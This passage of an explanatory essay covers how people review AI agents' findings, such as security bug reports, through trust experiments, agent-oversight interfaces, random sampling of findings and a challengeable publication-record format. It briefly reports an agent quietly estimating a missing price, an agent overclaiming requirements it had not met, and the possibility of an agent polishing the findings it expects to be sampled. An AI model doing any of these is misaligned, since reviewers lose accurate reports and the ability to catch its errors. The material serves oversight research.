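The record would also give the agent and model, the exact revision of the code, the build command and the date.

A reviewer who doubts that strangers can reach the fault can check the 12 lines that send the message without reading the rest of the agent's session. Seeing only the final output seriously handicaps reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output, and the agent never fully completed a task. The bugs were in the code's logic and internal state, and many different faults could produce the same output.

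Because the claims are separate, the dispute over severity doesn't stop the developers from fixing the crash.

The recorded revision also lets the team return to the finding months later, as Baxevanis recommends. If the script still crashes that revision but not the latest release, someone has probably fixed the fault. If it crashes neither, the team should look for a difference in the environment and reconsider the original result.

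### Does evidence help people catch errors?

All of this depends on reviewers actually using the evidence. They might instead take its presence as a reason not to check.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got citations to web pages found by searching for the answer's text, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

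In Ding and colleagues' study, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. They state in the abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they don't test this directly. In their statistical model, having citations adds 0.39 points and making them random subtracts 0.27. Random citations therefore score about 0.13 points above none, and the paper doesn't report whether that difference is significant. The analysis also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

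Participants could see a citation's web address by resting the mouse on it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They trusted those 193 answers less, though they may have checked them because they already had doubts. The study also didn't score the answers for accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra trust in answers with citations was misplaced.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults, using answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The experiment did not test whether people could tell a true answer from a false one.

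In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, for 100 answers of which 30 are wrong.

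| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 8 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 6 of 30 | 11 of 70 | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 18 of 30 | 1 of 70 | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who saw the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and were as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The paragraphs saved time without leading people to accept so many wrong answers, though they made people reject more right ones.

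Irons and colleagues tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer might do less harm. Professional reviewers might also be more careful than paid volunteers, although the experiment did not test this.

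### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's session is harder to review than a single extracted answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

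The second study compared ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two types of summary, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. But participants who accepted wrong results often justified this by saying the process looked reasonable.

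Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list, with links from each requirement to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged four results with it and four with the original display. They were 77% accurate with the new interface and 73% with the original, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. The new one helped them catch those errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong result, averaging 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the original.

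The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this was structured evidence, not grounded evidence. Showing a check mark only after a separate program confirms the requirement might work better, but the study did not test this.

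### Making people more likely to check

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that telling reviewers to be more careful does little, because people rely too much on AI when checking takes too much effort. In the research it cites, explanations reduced this overreliance when they made checking easier. That fits the animal-article experiment, in which the AI explanation was quick to read but gave people no independent way to check the answer, while the paragraphs contained text to compare it with. Most of the human oversight research the paper relies on predates agents that work for long periods, so the effect may differ when people review those agents' work.

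Another approach is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the agent's. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, lists this among several ways to keep people from accepting answers automatically. It also cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

Hiding the model's answer can deprive reviewers of useful help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions from a group with low confidence scores. Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy on the 46 questions the model had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the model's answers, avoided this imbalance, but their accuracy was about the same as without help.

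*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of people who review AI-written code changes, leaves open which kinds of evidence improve review. It suggests testing provenance records, logs of checks and records of the reasons for a change. A team can run a small test like this by slipping known false findings into its queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Checking a sample

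Reviewers who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share p of all findings is false, the chance that n randomly chosen findings are all true is about

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of findings are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n findings contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. When n is reasonably large, that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

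| Findings checked, none false | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a reviewer checks 60 findings from a batch of 600 and none is false, about 30 in the batch could still be false. If one of the 60 is false, the upper limit on the share of false findings rises to just under 8%.

The sample has to be random because false findings are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 500 of the 600 findings are crashes, all of them real, and the other 100 are claims about access rights, of which 40 are false. A reviewer who checks the first 60 crashes finds no errors and may conclude that the error rate is below 5%, when it is 6.7%. A random sample of 60 would contain about four false findings, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. The reviewer should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare some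 findings more carefully than others. To conclude that the error rate for access claims alone is below 5%, the reviewer needs to check about 60 of them and find no errors.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every false finding they check. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw AI explanations caught only about 40% of wrong answers. If reviewers caught false findings at that rate, seeing none in a sample of 60 would be compatible with an error rate of about 12%. Rerunning the evidence is therefore more useful than reading additional write-ups.

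Sampling limits the share of false findings but not the damage that one of them can do. If 8 of 400 findings are critical, a random sample of 60 has about a 27% chance of missing all eight. A false critical finding might lead to an emergency release that takes the team 100 hours. If 5% of critical findings are false, the expected waste is five hours per finding, so a two-hour review of each is worthwhile. For a minor finding that would waste ten hours if false, the expected waste at the same rate is only half an hour, and a sample is enough.

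A team should review every finding that could trigger an emergency release, a public warning or an action it can't undo. It should also sample the findings the agent rated minor, because the agent may have underestimated some of them.

### Who should make the final decision?

At the Ethereum Foundation, agents only make suggestions. A person decides which suggestions are real, which duplicate known issues, and what the team discloses and when. Baxevanis says the time researchers once spent developing and pursuing hypotheses now goes into judging them, and considers this a better use of human judgment. But if agents keep producing candidates faster, reviewers will have to keep up or more claims will go unchecked.

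Human review offers little protection if the reviewer sees only the agent's account. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that a human check is only as strong as the layer the reviewer can observe. In the decoder example, a reviewer who approves the finding after reading only a summary would not learn that the program restarts by itself.

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, questions how much of this judging outsiders can do. Open-source maintainers are normally free to ignore what strangers send them, but for years he taught new team members that vulnerability reports were an exception. Reporters offered rare insight and kept the flaw secret until a fix was ready, so maintainers owed them a prompt investigation and credit.

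Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that the insight in a vulnerability report and the secrecy around it are both worth less now. Maintainers can run the same models as reporters, so the insight is no longer scarce, and secrecy protects users less because attackers can run those models too. The hard part is determining which potential flaws are real, and Valsorda thinks outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. He estimates that a security inbox now contains about as much noise as a model's raw output.

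He writes only that the years of special treatment "might be over". He also concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, though he expects openly available ones to catch up within one to three months. A small project may still lack the time to run them well.

A good reproducer reduces maintainers' need to trust the stranger who reports a bug, because they can run the script and see the crash themselves. They still have to decide whether the crash breaches the project's security, and if their own agent would have written the same script overnight, the stranger has saved them little work.

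Valsorda and Baxevanis agree that assessment is now the main work. Valsorda mainly disputes the older duty to prioritize every outside report, and he suggests that projects run models on their own code as part of their routine automated tests. He doesn't propose that a model make the final decision.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic for findings that no outside firm has reviewed. This can make sense when they know the code well. The decoder's author might remember in two minutes that an earlier filter blocks the message, while an outside reviewer might need an hour to find the filter. Skipping the outside review also gets real flaws to the maintainers sooner. But false reports could take up all of a volunteer's free time. The maintainers should make this choice because they would have to do the reviewing, and anyone who sends them unreviewed findings should clearly label them as unreviewed.

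### Records that outsiders can challenge

Once someone has approved and published a finding, other people need a way to contest it. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for publication records called PAC-2026, which is meant to let an outsider reconstruct the basis of a published claim and dispute it without access to the publisher's private records.

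The main problem for reviewers is that a claim can change after they approve it. Suppose a reviewer approves a report that rates a decoder fault as "medium" severity. An editor then changes the rating to "high" and removes the sentence saying that the program restarts. The test results and the approval are authentic, but they belong to the earlier version.

PAC-2026 requires the publisher to meet six obligations. The examples apply them to the decoder report:

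| Subject | What the publisher has to show | Decoder report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Each claim is linked to the evidence required for this version | The crash claim links to the script and its output |
| Runs | Every required run is listed with its status and results | The record lists three runs and the control |
| Measurements | Each required measurement is marked as made, not made or impossible to verify | Number of affected computers: not measured |
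| Approval | An authorized person approved this exact version | The approval covers the "medium" rating |
| Presentation | The page readers see matches the approved record, including its limits | The page says that the program restarts |
| History | Later events are added without erasing earlier ones | A dispute over severity stays on record |

Each check ends in a pass, a fail or "cannot verify". Publication requires six passes, so excellent evidence can't make up for a missing approval. The publisher can pass the measurement check by admitting that it did not measure something, because that check covers honest disclosure, not the quality of the science.

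When all six checks pass, the publisher gets a permit to publish that version once. If the editor changes "medium" to "high", an authorized person has to approve the new wording, and the publisher has to repeat all six checks.

After publication, the record can gain challenges, responses, corrections, replacements or withdrawals, each linked to the version it concerns. If the publisher can't verify the current status, it has to state that on the page instead of showing the last known status. A reader who returns to the decoder report a year later could see the original rating, the objection to it and the correction.

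Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules in ten simplified computer models with 110,764 possible states and found no violations. They also deliberately broke the rules in 76 ways, and each break produced the expected failure. These results are evidence that the rules are consistent within the models. Nobody has yet tested in the field whether publishers would accept the extra work or whether outsiders would find more errors.

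Under this format, an authorized person can still approve a false claim, and the record will then preserve that approval accurately. Tiltack and colleagues cite another study in which an automatic checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that had been labeled unsupported. Recording which answers the checker accepted would not have corrected those decisions.

A publisher can also hide the latest objection by leaving it out of the record, because the shortened record can still pass the history check, as a shortened hash chain can. A challenger can reduce this risk by sending a dated copy to an independent archive.
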